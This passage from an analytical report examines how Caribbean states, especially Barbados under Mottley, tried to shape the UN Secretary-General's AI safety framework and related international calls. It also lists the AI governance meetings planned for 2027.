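Costa Rica has a stronger claim than the task force to have influenced Guterres's plans. Its minister gave the July dialogue a list of five items, and four months later Guterres asked for something close to each of them: common terminology, comparable evaluations, basic transparency, lessons from serious incidents and the capacity to test AI in local settings. Many experts want the same things, so the match does not prove that Costa Rica influenced him.

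The seventh recommendation had perhaps the best result. Mottley complained in Bridgetown that small states often get no chance to comment on rules that affect them. Guterres added that 111 of the countries at the July dialogue had never taken part in any discussion on AI. That can hardly be literally true, since every UN member could vote on the General Assembly's AI resolutions in 2024, but it fits the earlier count of 118 countries outside the main initiatives. The summit gave one Caribbean leader a large audience, but the task force had wanted a common position for the whole region, which one well-known prime minister cannot establish alone.

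### Scepticism in the Barbadian press

Robert Chase's Barbados Today column *Do they really think Skynet is coming?* (2026) takes its title from the murderous computer system in the Terminator films. Chase's answer was "Maybe," and he pays attention when the people who build powerful AI say it needs safeguards. But while global experts discussed how to manage AI, he wrote, "my thoughts are closer to home."

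Chase doesn't dismiss the danger, but he doubts that a debate about it is what Barbados most needs. The financial regulators' report gives his doubt some support, because it had just found nothing urgent in a major industry. But a country that starts to prepare only after a serious incident will have to rely on the few specialists it has at the time. The framework's supporters would convince more Barbadians if they could say which local office would respond to an incident.

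### From Bridgetown to the meetings of 2027

Two other appeals overlap with the one from Bridgetown. Finland's president, Alexander Stubb, and Norway's prime minister, Jonas Gahr Støre, issued a Call for Control of Frontier AI Models, which 32 states and the European Commission had signed by 20 November. On that date, Macron's Paris Call for AI Security had the support of 17 states and 10 AI developers. In Bridgetown, Macron said 18 heads of state or government and 11 AI leaders supported it.

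The Nordic call may have influenced the summit more than the Caribbean report did. Telecompaper's *UN Special Summit on AI Safety* reports that Finland's minister Lulu Ranne said the summit had heeded the call, though a Finnish minister has an obvious reason to say this about the Finnish president's initiative. However, Mottley said that participants wanted support for an international initiative to keep frontier models under human control, which seems to refer to the same call, or at least the same idea. The French call is unusual because developers joined it alongside governments, and outsiders need developers' cooperation to test the models.

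Supporters of all three appeals can try again at several meetings in 2027:

| Date | Meeting | Possible use |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 3–4 May | UN dialogue in New York | Saint Kitts and Nevis is co-chair and will help write the summary |
| 21–22 June | AI summit in Geneva | The Swiss government wants to stress the participation of developing countries |
| During the year | Britain's G20 presidency | The proposed Manchester Compact |
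| November | End of Guterres's one-year period | A finished framework, if governments have agreed on one |

The New York session is the most natural place for the framework, and a Caribbean ambassador will be able, as co-chair, to keep it on the agenda. But a co-chair has to be even-handed, and governments do not negotiate a text at the session. The dialogue also has no mandate beyond that session, so the framework would need another forum for the remaining six months.

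Britain's plan carries more weight because the G20 includes the United States, China and the EU. The UK Prime Minister's Office set it out on 30 November 2026 in *We need to draw a line in the sand - humans must remain in control of AI*. The Manchester Compact would cover human oversight, disclosure of risks and incidents, independent checks, and beneficial use. Guterres's framework also includes disclosure and independent checks, so one agreement could serve both. If the G20 writes it first, no Caribbean government will have a vote, since none is a member. *PM meeting with Prime Minister Mottley of Barbados* (Prime Minister's Office, 2026) records that Andy Burnham, the British prime minister, met Mottley on 2 November, before a Commonwealth summit in Antigua. Small states usually get a sentence into a G20 text through contacts like this.

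Caribbean governments have about five months to prepare for the New York session. If the UN asks for proposals in March again, the region would need a common request by early spring. The task force's report is the closest thing the region has to a draft of one.
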